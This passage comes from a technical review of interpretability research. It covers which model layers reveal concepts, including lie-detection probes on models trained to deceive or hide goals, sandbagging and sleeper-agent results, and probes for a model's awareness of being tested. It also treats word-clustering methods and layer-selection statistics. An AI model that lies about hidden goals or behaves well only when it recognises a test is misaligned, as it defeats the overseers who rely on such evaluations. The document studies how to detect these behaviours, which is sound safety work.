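| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 33 | 6 | 1 to 32 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 23 | 31 | 18 to 47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 27 | 26 | 9 to 61 |

For the 4B model, the best layer is next to the output by one method and near the input by the other. As with harmful intent, the AUROCs (0.998 or more) are too high to rank the layers reliably. All four intervals include the depth where Boxo and colleagues suggest detection peaks, about two thirds of the way through the model, but they also include most other depths.

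To compare the effect of layer with that of other choices, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, training facts, tokens and layers, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the honest and dishonest instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts used for training | 2.5% | 4.5% |
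| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

A general instruction to be deceptive produced a probe with an AUROC of 0.374 on known facts from MASK. An instruction about dishonesty under pressure produced one with an AUROC of 0.697 at the same layer.

The choice of layer may still matter, despite the small figure for layers. The Gemma comparison covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, so the result may not hold for the first few layers or the last. The calculation also measures a layer's average effect. If a layer helped with one instruction and hurt with another, the two effects would largely cancel, and the difference would count as unexplained variation, which made up 23.6 percent in Gemma. Still, researchers who compare layers using a single instruction may be studying the less important of the two choices.

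### Models trained to lie, and probes that read several layers

Cooney and colleagues (2026) tested lie detectors on models that lie because of their training, with nothing in the prompt to reveal the lie. According to Al Zami and colleagues, Cooney's team first showed that many existing models of this kind don't hold the belief they deny, so there is no lie to find at any layer. The team then trained Qwen models with 27 billion parameters and verified the models' beliefs. Detectors that use activations performed much worse on these models, but a detector that reads the model's written reasoning still performed well.

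Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results in the same setting with probes that read six layers, evenly spaced from 30 to 90 percent of the model's depth. The simplest version trains a linear probe on each layer and averages those that fit the training data well enough. The most flexible, called an axial probe, is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers. It can learn which layers to use for each kind of falsehood, so nobody has to pick a layer in advance.

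They distinguish two kinds of falsehood. A contextual falsehood contradicts something earlier in the transcript, such as a test result the model has just seen. An introspective falsehood can't be recognised from the transcript, because it depends on what the model believes or was trained to do. Contextual falsehoods are far easier to collect, and the training set has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain them.

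One test used two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. One has the goal, so its denial is a lie, and the other doesn't. After the researchers removed the models' written reasoning, the transcripts had the same structure. The axial probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on other data, it caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials. Because the two models were trained differently, some of the separation could come from differences between them rather than from lying. But the probe was trained on other data, which gave it no obvious reason to score the lying model higher.

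This is good evidence that introspective lies can be recovered. It is weaker evidence for reading several layers, because Hollinsworth and colleagues also used far more varied training data and a different method of questioning. They added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores when the model's answer was "Yes" and when it was "No". This comparison cancels much of what the two versions share, as contrast pairs do. A fair test of the layers would be to train the same probe on the same data, first with one layer and then with six.

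A probe can also do well on contextual falsehoods without access to the deceiver's activations. *AgentDecept* (2026) fed transcripts of a Gemini model working as an agent to GLM-4.7-Flash and trained a probe on GLM's activations at layer 27. The probe detected Gemini's falsifications with an AUROC of 0.979. GLM received only the transcripts, so the evidence must have been in the text. Here too, detection depended heavily on the threshold. The probe caught 57 percent of the falsified transcripts at a 2 percent false alarm rate and 19 percent at a 1 percent rate.

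### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) searched 11 models from three families for the layer at which a probe can best tell test prompts from prompts in ordinary use.

Manek built the probe from 203 pairs of prompts, in which an answer such as "A" or "B" marks the situation as a test or as real use. At each layer, the probe's direction is the average activation at the answer token for tests minus the average for real use, with no further training. Manek then scored 400 other prompts, half of them from tests, by averaging over all their tokens, and also asked each model directly whether the prompt came from a test or from real use.

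| Model | Relative depth of best layer | AUROC at that layer | Model's accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.96 | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.97 | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.02 | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.03 | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.89 | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.98 | 0.66 | 61% |
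| Gemma 2 27B | 0.30 | 0.59 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.38 | 0.87 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.43 | 0.69 | 52% |

Manek's main finding is that the best layer is late in small models and early in large ones, in both Qwen and Gemma. The smallest Qwen model is an exception, with its best layer a third of the way up. Only one Gemma model peaks early, and its probe does little better than guessing, so the position of its peak means very little. The two Llama models are too close in size to show a trend. The evidence for the shift therefore comes mostly from five Qwen models.

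The earlier study *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) also found early peaks, at layer 2 of Qwen 2.5 32B and layer 3 of Gemma 3 27B. It suggests that models with early peaks may have seen some of the test material in training. Manek checked for this by giving each model the first 60 percent of a question and comparing its continuation with the real one. The overlap was low in every model, which makes simple memorisation unlikely.

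Manek suggests, cautiously, that larger models may represent the testing situation more abstractly and therefore earlier. The position of the peak in Qwen 14B makes that hard to believe. The model has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.02 is layer 1. Manek collected each layer's activations before its attention block and counted layers from 1, which means that the peak is at the embedding, before the model has combined any words. At that point, the activation at the answer token depends only on which answer it is. The direction can then be no more than a difference between the embeddings of the possible answers. A prompt's score is

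score = average over all tokens of (embedding of the token · direction)

Each token contributes a fixed amount to a prompt's score regardless of context, so shuffling the words would leave the score unchanged. An AUROC of 0.75 at this layer therefore shows that the test prompts use somewhat different words from the others, but not that the model recognises a test. It is unsurprising that such an arbitrary direction does fairly well, since this layer was the best of 48 and random directions separated Llorente-Saguer's harmful and harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.64.

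The peak in Qwen 32B comes one layer later, where tokens have exchanged only a little information, and vocabulary is probably the main cause there too. So the best layer may move because the probe finds a different property in large models than in small ones. Clustering at such an early layer might separate test prompts from ordinary ones, but only while the test prompts have distinctive wording.

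A probe's success is also weak evidence that the model can report the same information. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probe had the highest AUROC of all, but the model was right only 51 percent of the time when asked and gave a usable answer to only 60 percent of the questions.

A fixed rule such as "use the middle layer" fits these results poorly. In seven of the 11 models, the best layer for test awareness lies outside the middle third of the network's depth (0.33 to 0.67). But Manek reports only the best layer for each model, so the middle layer might have been nearly as good. For deception, published probes work at 0.28 of the depth in one model and near the middle in others, and Kumar's intervals are too wide to rule out either. The middle is a reasonable place to start, but neither deception nor test awareness has a known depth that carries over from one model to the next.

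### What researchers have found without labelled lies

Nearly all of this evidence comes from probes trained on labelled examples. It shows which layers deception can be recovered from, but deceptive texts may not form clusters at those layers.

The best-known unsupervised result comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features for lying, deception and power-seeking, and strengthening or weakening such features changed the model's output accordingly. But they examined only one layer, halfway through the model, partly because they expected to find abstract features there. Their result therefore confirms that a middle layer contains such features, but not that other layers lack them or represent them less clearly.

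These features also don't detect lies as such, because they may respond to deception as a topic. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Their SAEs explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, so the rest could still contain a faint sign of deception.

K-means with two clusters tends to split the data along the direction in which activations vary most, so that direction provides further evidence. For each Gemma 3 model, Kumar trained one probe on this direction alone and another on the ten most variable directions. The third column of the table gives a rough estimate of how well two clusters would match the labels, assuming that honest and deceptive texts form two equal bell curves along the most variable direction and that k-means cuts halfway between them.

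| Model | AUROC with one direction | Estimated ARI of two clusters | AUROC with ten directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.67 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

A probe using ten directions separates the texts almost perfectly, but two clusters would hardly match that separation, except perhaps in the 12B model. Half the prompts in the texts' source dataset ask for false answers, so the contrast should be more prominent there than in ordinary use.

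Kumar also concludes that deception forms no statistically significant subspace, but the test behind this claim could hardly have found one. It takes the differences between paired deceptive and honest activations, reverses the signs of some at random, and checks whether the real differences vary more strongly along any direction. If each reversal flips a whole vector, it leaves the vector's squares and products unchanged:

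(−*x*)(−*y*) = *xy*

The randomised data therefore have at least as much variance around their average as the real data, whether or not deception has a direction of its own. The AUROCs in the table don't depend on this test.

A direction with high variance also may not work on new kinds of deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on the Roleplaying dataset at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on other datasets. On Sandbagging, a probe that used the whole activation had an AUROC of 0.61. When they used examples from the test datasets to pick about 14 useful directions out of the 100 most variable ones at the same layer, the AUROC rose to 0.83. Picking the same number by variance alone did far worse on both Sandbagging and Insider Trading Report.

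Results from models trained to misbehave might be misleadingly favourable. Researchers train sleeper agents, for example, to act badly when a trigger appears in the prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who detected such models with simple probes, and Wen and colleagues (2024), who found the same probes ineffective on a more realistic model. If training makes a behaviour unusually prominent, clusters in such a model would be weak evidence about deception that arises in other ways.

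Al Zami and colleagues came closer to searching without labelled lies. They had models play deceptive and honest characters, averaged the activations for each character, and subtracted the honest average from the deceptive one. In three of four models, a middle-layer direction computed this way ranked lies across datasets better than probes trained on one dataset. But it mostly reflected the wording. Among replies with identical wording, their three main directions of this kind did no better than random directions in Llama and Qwen.

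To find out whether a model knows an answer, Al Zami and colleagues built another direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private, unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denial after every question and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials clearly in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. It may reflect differences between the questions rather than what the model knows, since a text classifier could tell the two sets apart 95 percent of the time. When they rebuilt the direction from more closely matched questions, it still passed the tests they had set in advance, although a classifier could tell those questions apart 86 percent of the time.

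Both methods start from groups that the researchers chose, so neither shows that lies would form a cluster of their own. A good test would be to cluster the activations from Llama's 190 identical replies at every layer and compare the clusters with the labels, because the wording of the reply couldn't explain a match. The replies answer different questions, so the algorithm might well sort them by subject, with biology in one cluster and computer security in another. If it did so at every layer while a probe could still pick out the lies, choosing a better layer would not be enough to make the lies form a cluster.

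## Whether the pattern holds across models and methods, and how to choose layers

Most of the evidence on how word clusters change with depth comes from BERT. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment on seven 12-layer models. They used two versions of BERT (one reads capital letters, the other converts all text to lower case), the related models RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet, and two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa.

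Their method, ConceptX, follows that of Dalvi and colleagues, using Ward's method to form 1,000 clusters at every layer and a 90 percent threshold for a match. The new sample has ten occurrences of each of 25,000 words from English news. It leaves out words that occurred fewer than ten times, whereas Dalvi and colleagues left out those that occurred more than ten times, so it tests the pattern on more common words.

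The pattern was similar in every model except ALBERT. Clusters that matched letter sequences, suffixes or the context-free word lists (WordNet and LIWC) were most common in the first layers. Clusters that matched parts of speech and other grammatical labels were most common around layers 8 to 10. In the last layers, no category consistently dominated.

Each curve is scaled to its own maximum, as in the earlier BERT study, so even a peak may represent few clusters. In the cased BERT, an average of only about 1 percent of the clusters in each layer matched a suffix.

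Sajjad and colleagues suggest that clusters in the last layers follow the task the model was trained for. They had no labels for the model's output, so they inferred this from a decline in matches with other categories. Matches with parts of speech and phrase types dropped sharply in the last layers of XLNet and mBERT but much less in BERT. BERT and mBERT were both trained to fill in masked words, so the training task alone can't explain why they differ.

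### ALBERT and the multilingual models

ALBERT applies the same weights at all 12 layers, while the other six models learn separate weights for each. Its clusters changed much less with depth, and all the human categories were still present in its last layers. A plausible reason is that layers with their own weights can specialise, for example in combining word pieces or preparing the output, while ALBERT uses the same weights for everything. If so, the usual sequence depends partly on this specialisation and not only on how many layers a vector has passed through. ALBERT also differs from BERT in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive but not a controlled test.

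In the multilingual models, more clusters matched letter sequences. In XLM-RoBERTa, up to 25 percent of clusters matched suffixes. Multilingual tokenizers have to cover many languages with one vocabulary, so they cut English words into smaller pieces, which more words share. However, mBERT's tokenizer produced only 13 percent more pieces than the cased BERT's on this sample, so tokenization may not be the whole cause.

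The multilingual models also matched more grammatical labels. At mBERT's best layer, 38.9 percent of clusters matched a part of speech, about 18 percentage points more than in the uncased BERT. Sajjad and colleagues speculate that harder training tasks make a model learn more grammar. Shared word pieces could explain some of these matches, since a cluster of words ending in "ed" would be mostly past-tense verbs. Because the sample was entirely English, the experiment can't show whether these models group words by language.

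### What counts as a match

The formula in the paper appears to contain an error. It divides the number of words that a cluster and a category have in common by *J*, which the paper defines as the number of words in the human category:

match if (words in both) / *J* ≥ 0.9

Suppose 10,000 of the 25,000 words are nouns, and a cluster consists of 25 nouns. The formula gives 25/10,000, or 0.25 percent, so the cluster fails to match "noun" even though it contains only nouns. To pass, it would have to contain 9,000 nouns. Almost no cluster could match a large category under this formula, yet about a quarter of mBERT's clusters matched a part of speech.

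The appendix implies a different divisor, the size of the cluster. In its example, a cluster containing only "good" and "great" matches "adjective" because more than 90 percent of its words are adjectives. By that calculation, the 25 nouns score 100 percent. Hawasly and colleagues, two of whom helped develop ConceptX, also divide by cluster size in their later formula. The published conference version by Sajjad and colleagues still prints *J*, but the reported percentages make sense only with cluster size as the divisor, so *J* is probably a misprint and not a fault in the results.

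Dividing by cluster size makes small clusters easy to match by chance. If 40 percent of words are nouns, two words chosen at random are both nouns 16 percent of the time, but the chance that at least 90 percent of 25 random words are nouns is less than one in a million. Sajjad and colleagues rejected the elbow method, a standard way of choosing the number of clusters, because it led to many clusters with fewer than five words and misleadingly high scores.

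### The clusters that match no category

The first two numeric columns of the table show the share of clusters that match at least one human category, averaged over the layers. The last two show the share that match a part of speech. The coarser labels merge categories such as singular and plural nouns.

| Model | Any category | Any category, coarser labels | Part of speech | Part of speech, coarser labels |
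|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 47.2% | 61.5% | 13% | 42% |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4% | 63.6% | 16% | 43% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% | 62.9% | 18% | 43% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% | 64.0% | 17% | 42% |
| XLNet | 43.6% | 55.3% | 17% | 39% |
| mBERT | 66.0% | 77.7% | 26% | 53% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 72.4% | 81.0% | 24% | 47% |

The share of clusters that match no category ranges from 27.6 percent in XLM-RoBERTa to 56.4 percent in XLNet. The curves by depth include only the matched clusters, so they would not show, for example, whether the unmatched clusters in early layers were based on meaning in context.

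Some of the unmatched clusters are easy to interpret. One contained place names and their related adjectives, pairs like "Japan" and "Japanese". Another contained the past, present and "-ing" forms of verbs with similar meanings. Both clusters cut across part-of-speech labels.

Sajjad and colleagues state that a combination of three categories can explain a majority of the clusters, but their figures support this only for the multilingual models. When a cluster may combine up to three parts of speech, 60 percent of clusters match in mBERT and 65 percent in XLM-RoBERTa, but only 38 to 45 percent match in the other five models. Allowing more labels per cluster also makes chance matches more likely, so these figures need to be compared with results for random groups of words.

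Coarser labels raised the same clusters' match with parts of speech by 22 to 29 percentage points. The share of a layer that looks "grammatical" therefore depends heavily on how fine the part-of-speech labels are.

### Changing the algorithm

Hawasly and colleagues compared Ward's method, k-means and the leaders algorithm on BERT models that they had fine-tuned to label words. Fine-tuning reorganises the upper layers around the labels, so the labels give a rough standard for judging clusters. The leaders algorithm goes through the tokens once and merges each one with an earlier token if the two are close enough. Ward's method then clusters the averages of the merged groups.

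On the same 245,000 tokens from the last layer, 60.2 percent of the k-means clusters matched a part of speech, compared with 47.8 percent for Ward's method. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, since a cluster needed more than five different words to count and Ward's method produced more small clusters. K-means needed 13.6 gigabytes of memory for the full data, while Ward's method needed 450 gigabytes for about a quarter of it.

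Their results for grammatical roles show that the algorithm can affect which layer looks best. The table gives the percentage of clusters that matched a role.

| Algorithm | Tokens | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward's method | 222,000 | 63.3 | 65.8 | 67.2 |
| Leaders, then Ward's method | 923,000 | 79.0 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| K-means | 923,000 | 75.2 | 75.3 | 76.8 |

A researcher would choose layer 10 using the leaders algorithm but layer 12 using k-means. The differences between layers are small, and the leaders algorithm depends on the arbitrary order in which it processes the tokens, so another run might rank the layers differently. This is also a reason not to read much into a best layer that one algorithm found in a single run.

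A newer alternative is to train a small network to form the groups. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, describe one that works as follows:

1. An encoder transforms each activation slightly.
2. The network replaces the result with the nearest of 400 learned vectors, called the codebook.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activation from that one vector.
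4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the error, and moves each codebook vector towards the average of the activations assigned to it.

All activations assigned to the same codebook vector form a group. Steps 2 and 4 resemble k-means, but the encoder can change the distances first. Each activation still belongs to exactly one group, unlike in an SAE.

Yu and colleagues compared the codebook with k-means and hierarchical clustering on film reviews, online comments and news, using BERT, RoBERTa, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B. For 500,000 tokens, the codebook took about nine minutes and 2.5 gigabytes of memory, while k-means took about seven minutes and 17.5 gigabytes. Hierarchical clustering took 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens and failed above 200,000.

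To test whether a group matters to the model, they removed its direction from the activation that the model uses for its decision:

new activation = *h* − [(*h* · *v*) / (*v* · *v*)] × *v*

Here *h* is the activation and *v* is the average vector of the group. They then measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. For online comments in Llama, confidence changed by 0.123 with the codebook, 0.080 with hierarchical clustering and 0.050 with k-means. In RoBERTa, the three methods were within 0.02 of one another on every dataset. When three other language models ranked the groups as explanations of the model's answers, the codebook came first in 8 of 12 comparisons, hierarchical clustering in 3 and k-means in 1.

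K-means did best when Hawasly and colleagues measured how well groups match grammatical labels, but usually did worst when Yu and colleagues measured the groups' connection to the model's answer. The measure based on confidence is imperfect because removing an average vector also removes whatever all activations at the layer have in common, which may disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the concept.

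The 2026 comparison also used only the last layer, so it can't show how the three methods would rank at a middle layer or whether they would agree on the depth at which a concept forms groups.

### Changing the number of clusters, the texts and the model

Changing the number of clusters within a moderate range had little effect. When Sajjad and colleagues used 600 clusters instead of 1,000, the curves by depth stayed largely the same. Yu and colleagues tried codebooks of 200, 400 and 800 vectors on one dataset in RoBERTa, and the change in confidence stayed between 0.71 and 0.73. Neither test covers the very small numbers of clusters that someone looking for a single "deceptive" group might use.

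The choice of texts can matter more. Sajjad and colleagues got similar curves from a second sample of rarer words, with small differences for the word lists because the sample contained many proper names. But when Hawasly and colleagues removed rare and very common words from their Llama-2-7B data, the share of parts of speech with at least one matching cluster at layer 20 fell from 56 to 29 percent. The filter also halved the amount of data, so either change could be responsible. For whole prompts, adding solved examples moved the subject clusters to earlier layers and made them much clearer.

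Evidence on model size is thin. The seven ConceptX models all have 12 layers, so we can't tell from them whether a pattern would appear at the same relative depth in a deeper network. Hawasly and colleagues clustered two versions of Llama-2-7B, but at only five layers (0, 3, 10, 20 and 32), and they compared the clusters only with parts of speech. Clusters from the version trained for chat matched slightly better in later layers. Five layers and one kind of label are too few to test whether concepts progress from form to meaning to output.

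Models of similar size can also differ considerably. In experiments by Coskun and colleagues, answer clusters appeared at relative depths from 0.53 to 0.75 in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so it is hard to isolate an effect of size by comparing one small model with one large one. Test awareness appears to move to earlier layers in larger Qwen models, but this shift is also hard to attribute to size because the probe may detect different properties in different models.

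Architecture could change the pattern, but these word-clustering studies don't address this. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Tokens sent to the same expert are updated by the same block, which might pull them into one cluster. Word-form clusters could last longer if the router relies on the token's identity, and topic clusters might form sooner if it relies on the subject. Researchers could check this by comparing the clusters at each layer with the experts each token went to.

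A vision transformer usually divides an image into patches and computes each patch's first vector from its pixels, instead of looking it up in a fixed vocabulary. The nearest equivalent to word form would be colour and texture, so early clusters would probably group patches that look alike. Later clusters depend on how the model was trained. A classifier has to keep the class of the image, while a model that predicts missing pixels also has to keep visual detail. In the image models discussed earlier, groups based on class formed at quite different depths.

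The word-clustering experiments of Dalvi, Sajjad, Hawasly, Yu and their colleagues include neither kind of architecture and no model larger than 7 billion parameters. Doimo and colleagues studied models with up to 70 billion parameters, but they clustered exam prompts rather than words. So none of these studies tests the full sequence from form to meaning to output on the same texts in a model comparable to the largest current ones.

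### Methods that combine several layers

An analyst could try to avoid choosing a layer by using several at once, most simply by joining a token's vectors from all layers into one long vector before clustering. The squared distance between two long vectors is the sum of the squared distances at each layer. If late activations are three times as long as early ones but otherwise arranged alike, their differences count nine times as much, and the clusters will mostly follow the late layers. Rescaling each layer first fixes this, but the result is still an average over layers that may group the texts differently.

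*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a codebook to connect two layers. An encoder takes the activation from the lower layer, and the network replaces it with one codebook vector. During training, the network picks this vector at random from the five nearest, favouring closer ones, so that more of the codebook is used. A decoder then predicts the activations at the higher layer. The main experiments connect layers 8 and 12 in BERT and RoBERTa, 28 and 32 in Llama-2-7B, and 32 and 36 in Qwen2.5-3B.

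Separate analyses of layers 8 and 12 may return many of the same groups because the residual stream carries information forward. A codebook that predicts layer 12 from layer 8 is meant to avoid this duplication. It should favour information that remains useful between those layers.

To test the groups, Garg and colleagues trained a probe to predict a text's label, such as "positive review", from the lower layer. For each text, they found the word that most influenced the model's answer and removed the direction of that word's codebook vector. The table shows the probe's accuracy on film reviews after this removal, and the results for a codebook that rebuilds the lower layer itself.

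| Model | Accuracy before removal | Single-layer codebook | Cross-layer codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| BERT | 82% | 76% | 53% |
| Llama-2-7B | 91% | 80% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87% | 61% | 61% |

Across the three datasets, the cross-layer version reduced accuracy more than the single-layer version in nine of 12 comparisons. Only three of those differences exceeded 3 percentage points, all in BERT or RoBERTa. In the two newer models, adding the second layer barely increased the drop in accuracy or slightly reduced it.

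RoBERTa still encodes sentiment after the direction is removed, even though the probe is then right only 6 percent of the time. With two labels, a probe with no information would be right about half the time, whereas flipping this probe's answers would make it right 94 percent of the time. Removing the direction probably pushed positive reviews to the negative side of the probe's boundary and negative ones to the positive side. This is good evidence that the codebook vectors are closely related to sentiment, but not that one vector contains all the information about it.

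The cross-layer groups seem easier for people to use than hierarchical clusters. Fourteen people saw word clouds for 19 film reviews, but not the reviews, and guessed whether the model had called each review positive or negative. They were right 78 percent of the time with the cross-layer groups and 54 percent with the clusters, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The study didn't include the single-layer codebook, so the improvement may come from the codebook rather than the second layer.

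Researchers using this method still have to choose layers, now two instead of one, and they can't see what happens between them. A group connecting layers 8 and 12 could reflect a concept that the model computes at layer 9 or one that was complete by layer 8. Because the higher layer is the last one in all four models, training favours information that matters for the output. If a model represents harmful intent at layer 8 but doesn't use it to predict the next token, the codebook might not capture it.

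A crosscoder extends the SAE to several layers. Garg and colleagues credit the idea to Lindsey and colleagues (2024). It gives each token one set of feature strengths, computed from all the layers, and uses them to rebuild the activation at every layer:

strength of a feature = max(0, sum over layers of [reading vector · activation] + constant)

rebuilt activation at a layer = sum over features of [strength × writing vector for that layer] + constant

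Each feature has a separate reading vector and writing vector for every layer. Training reduces the error at all layers together and penalises having many features active. An analyst gets a single feature for "riverbank", for example, instead of matching a feature at layer 8 with similar ones at layers 9 and 10. A concept can also change direction between layers and still count as one feature.

The lengths of the writing vectors preserve some information about depth. If the riverbank feature's vector has length 0.1 at layer 2, 1.5 at layer 8 and 0.3 at layer 20, the feature contributes most around layer 8. But these proportions are the same for every text. The meaning of "bank" may be clear after a few layers in "the boat hit the bank", but take more layers in a long paragraph that mentions a river only in its first sentence. The crosscoder gives the feature one strength in each text, so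 it can't show that the meaning appeared at layer 5 in one and layer 12 in the other. The lie detectors that read six layers have a related limitation, because one combined score doesn't show which layer first contained the evidence.

### Sweeping the layers and ruling out simple explanations

Given these results, it is better to compare all the layers than to start with a fixed rule such as "use the middle layer". This means clustering every layer, including the embedding, with the same texts, tokens and settings, and then finding out what each layer's clusters are based on. Two comparisons are especially useful because they test the simplest explanations for the clusters.

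The first comparison is with clusters that depend on token identity alone. For single words, the analyst replaces each activation with the average activation of the same token in other texts and runs the same algorithm. For whole prompts, the analyst can average the embeddings of all the tokens, which ignores word order and context. If the resulting clusters closely match the clusters from the original activations, the layer gives little evidence of anything beyond vocabulary.

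For the other comparison, the analyst groups the texts only by the model's next-token prediction, using either the most likely token or clusters of the predicted probabilities. For a masked-word model such as BERT, the analyst uses the prediction for the current position instead. A close match between these groups and the layer's clusters suggests that the clusters reflect the model's upcoming output.

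Suppose an analyst is looking for harmful intent and gets these invented scores:

| Layer | ARI with harm labels | ARI with token-identity clusters | ARI with next-token clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 28 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Layer 28 has the highest score for harm, but its clusters mostly follow the next token, perhaps because the model refuses many harmful requests with the same opening word. At layer 4, vocabulary explains most of the grouping. Layer 14 has the lowest score but is the best candidate, because neither vocabulary nor the next token explains its clusters well. The analyst still has to check other explanations, such as length, template and source dataset.

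A useful grouping should also stay similar when the sample of texts changes. The analyst can draw, say, 50 random samples with 80 percent of the texts in each, cluster every sample, and compute the ARI between pairs of clusterings on the texts they share (about 64 percent of the total). If the texts come from a few templates, it is better to leave out whole templates, because otherwise every sample will contain the same templates and clusters that merely follow them will look stable.

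K-means can give highly stable clusters even when the data have no separate groups, because it will cut a long, continuous cloud of points in nearly the same place every time. As in Abrahao's check, the analyst can run the same stability test on random points with the same covariance and look for layers where the clusters in the real data are clearly more stable.

### Choosing the layer without inflating the score

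Trying every layer creates a statistical problem. Suppose a concept has no effect on the clusters at any of a model's 32 layers. The analyst makes two clusters at each layer, decides in advance which one to call "harmful", and tests them on 100 prompts, half of them harmful. The true accuracy is 50 percent everywhere, but the measured accuracy varies by chance:

standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 5 percentage points

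The highest of 32 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.07 standard errors above the mean. So the expected accuracy of the best layer is

50 + 2.07 × 5 ≈ 60 percent

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller. If the 32 layers vary like eight independent ones, the expected best score is about 57 percent. Other choices increase the inflation. If the analyst decides which cluster to call harmful only after seeing the results, the expected best score across 32 independent layers rises to about 62 percent. Trying five numbers of clusters and two token positions at every layer gives 320 combinations. If these were all independent, the expected best score would be about 64 percent, even if the analyst named the clusters in advance.

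The remedy is to divide the texts into three sets. The analyst forms the clusters on one set, chooses the layer and all other settings on another, and measures the final score once on the third. Each new text is assigned to the cluster with the nearest centre. In the example, the chosen layer would score about 50 percent on the third set, because its higher score on the selection set was due to chance. The sets should differ in source or template where possible. A random split of one dataset prevents the inflation but leaves any quirk of the dataset in all three sets.

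When there are too few labelled texts for three sets, the analyst can shuffle the labels many times and record the best score over all layers after each shuffle. If the real best score is higher than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, luck alone is an unlikely explanation. This method accounts for the similarity between layers, and it takes little compute because the clustering doesn't use labels and so only has to run once. It doesn't protect against confounded data. If all the harmful prompts come from one dataset, the real labels will score higher than the shuffled ones because of that dataset's style.

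Reporting the score at every layer with its margin of error is also worthwhile. If layers 11 to 19 score about the same, calling layer 14 "the layer for harmful intent" suggests more precision than the data support.

All of this requires labels for the concept, but clustering is attractive mainly because it might find concepts nobody has labelled. Without labels, the analyst can choose layers whose clusters are stable and differ from both the token-identity and the next-token groupings. Keeping several layers makes sense, especially those on either side of a sharp change in the clusters. People who don't know which layer a cluster came from can then read sample texts from it and propose a name. To test the name, they use it to predict which new texts will fall into the cluster, including texts that share its vocabulary but not its supposed meaning.
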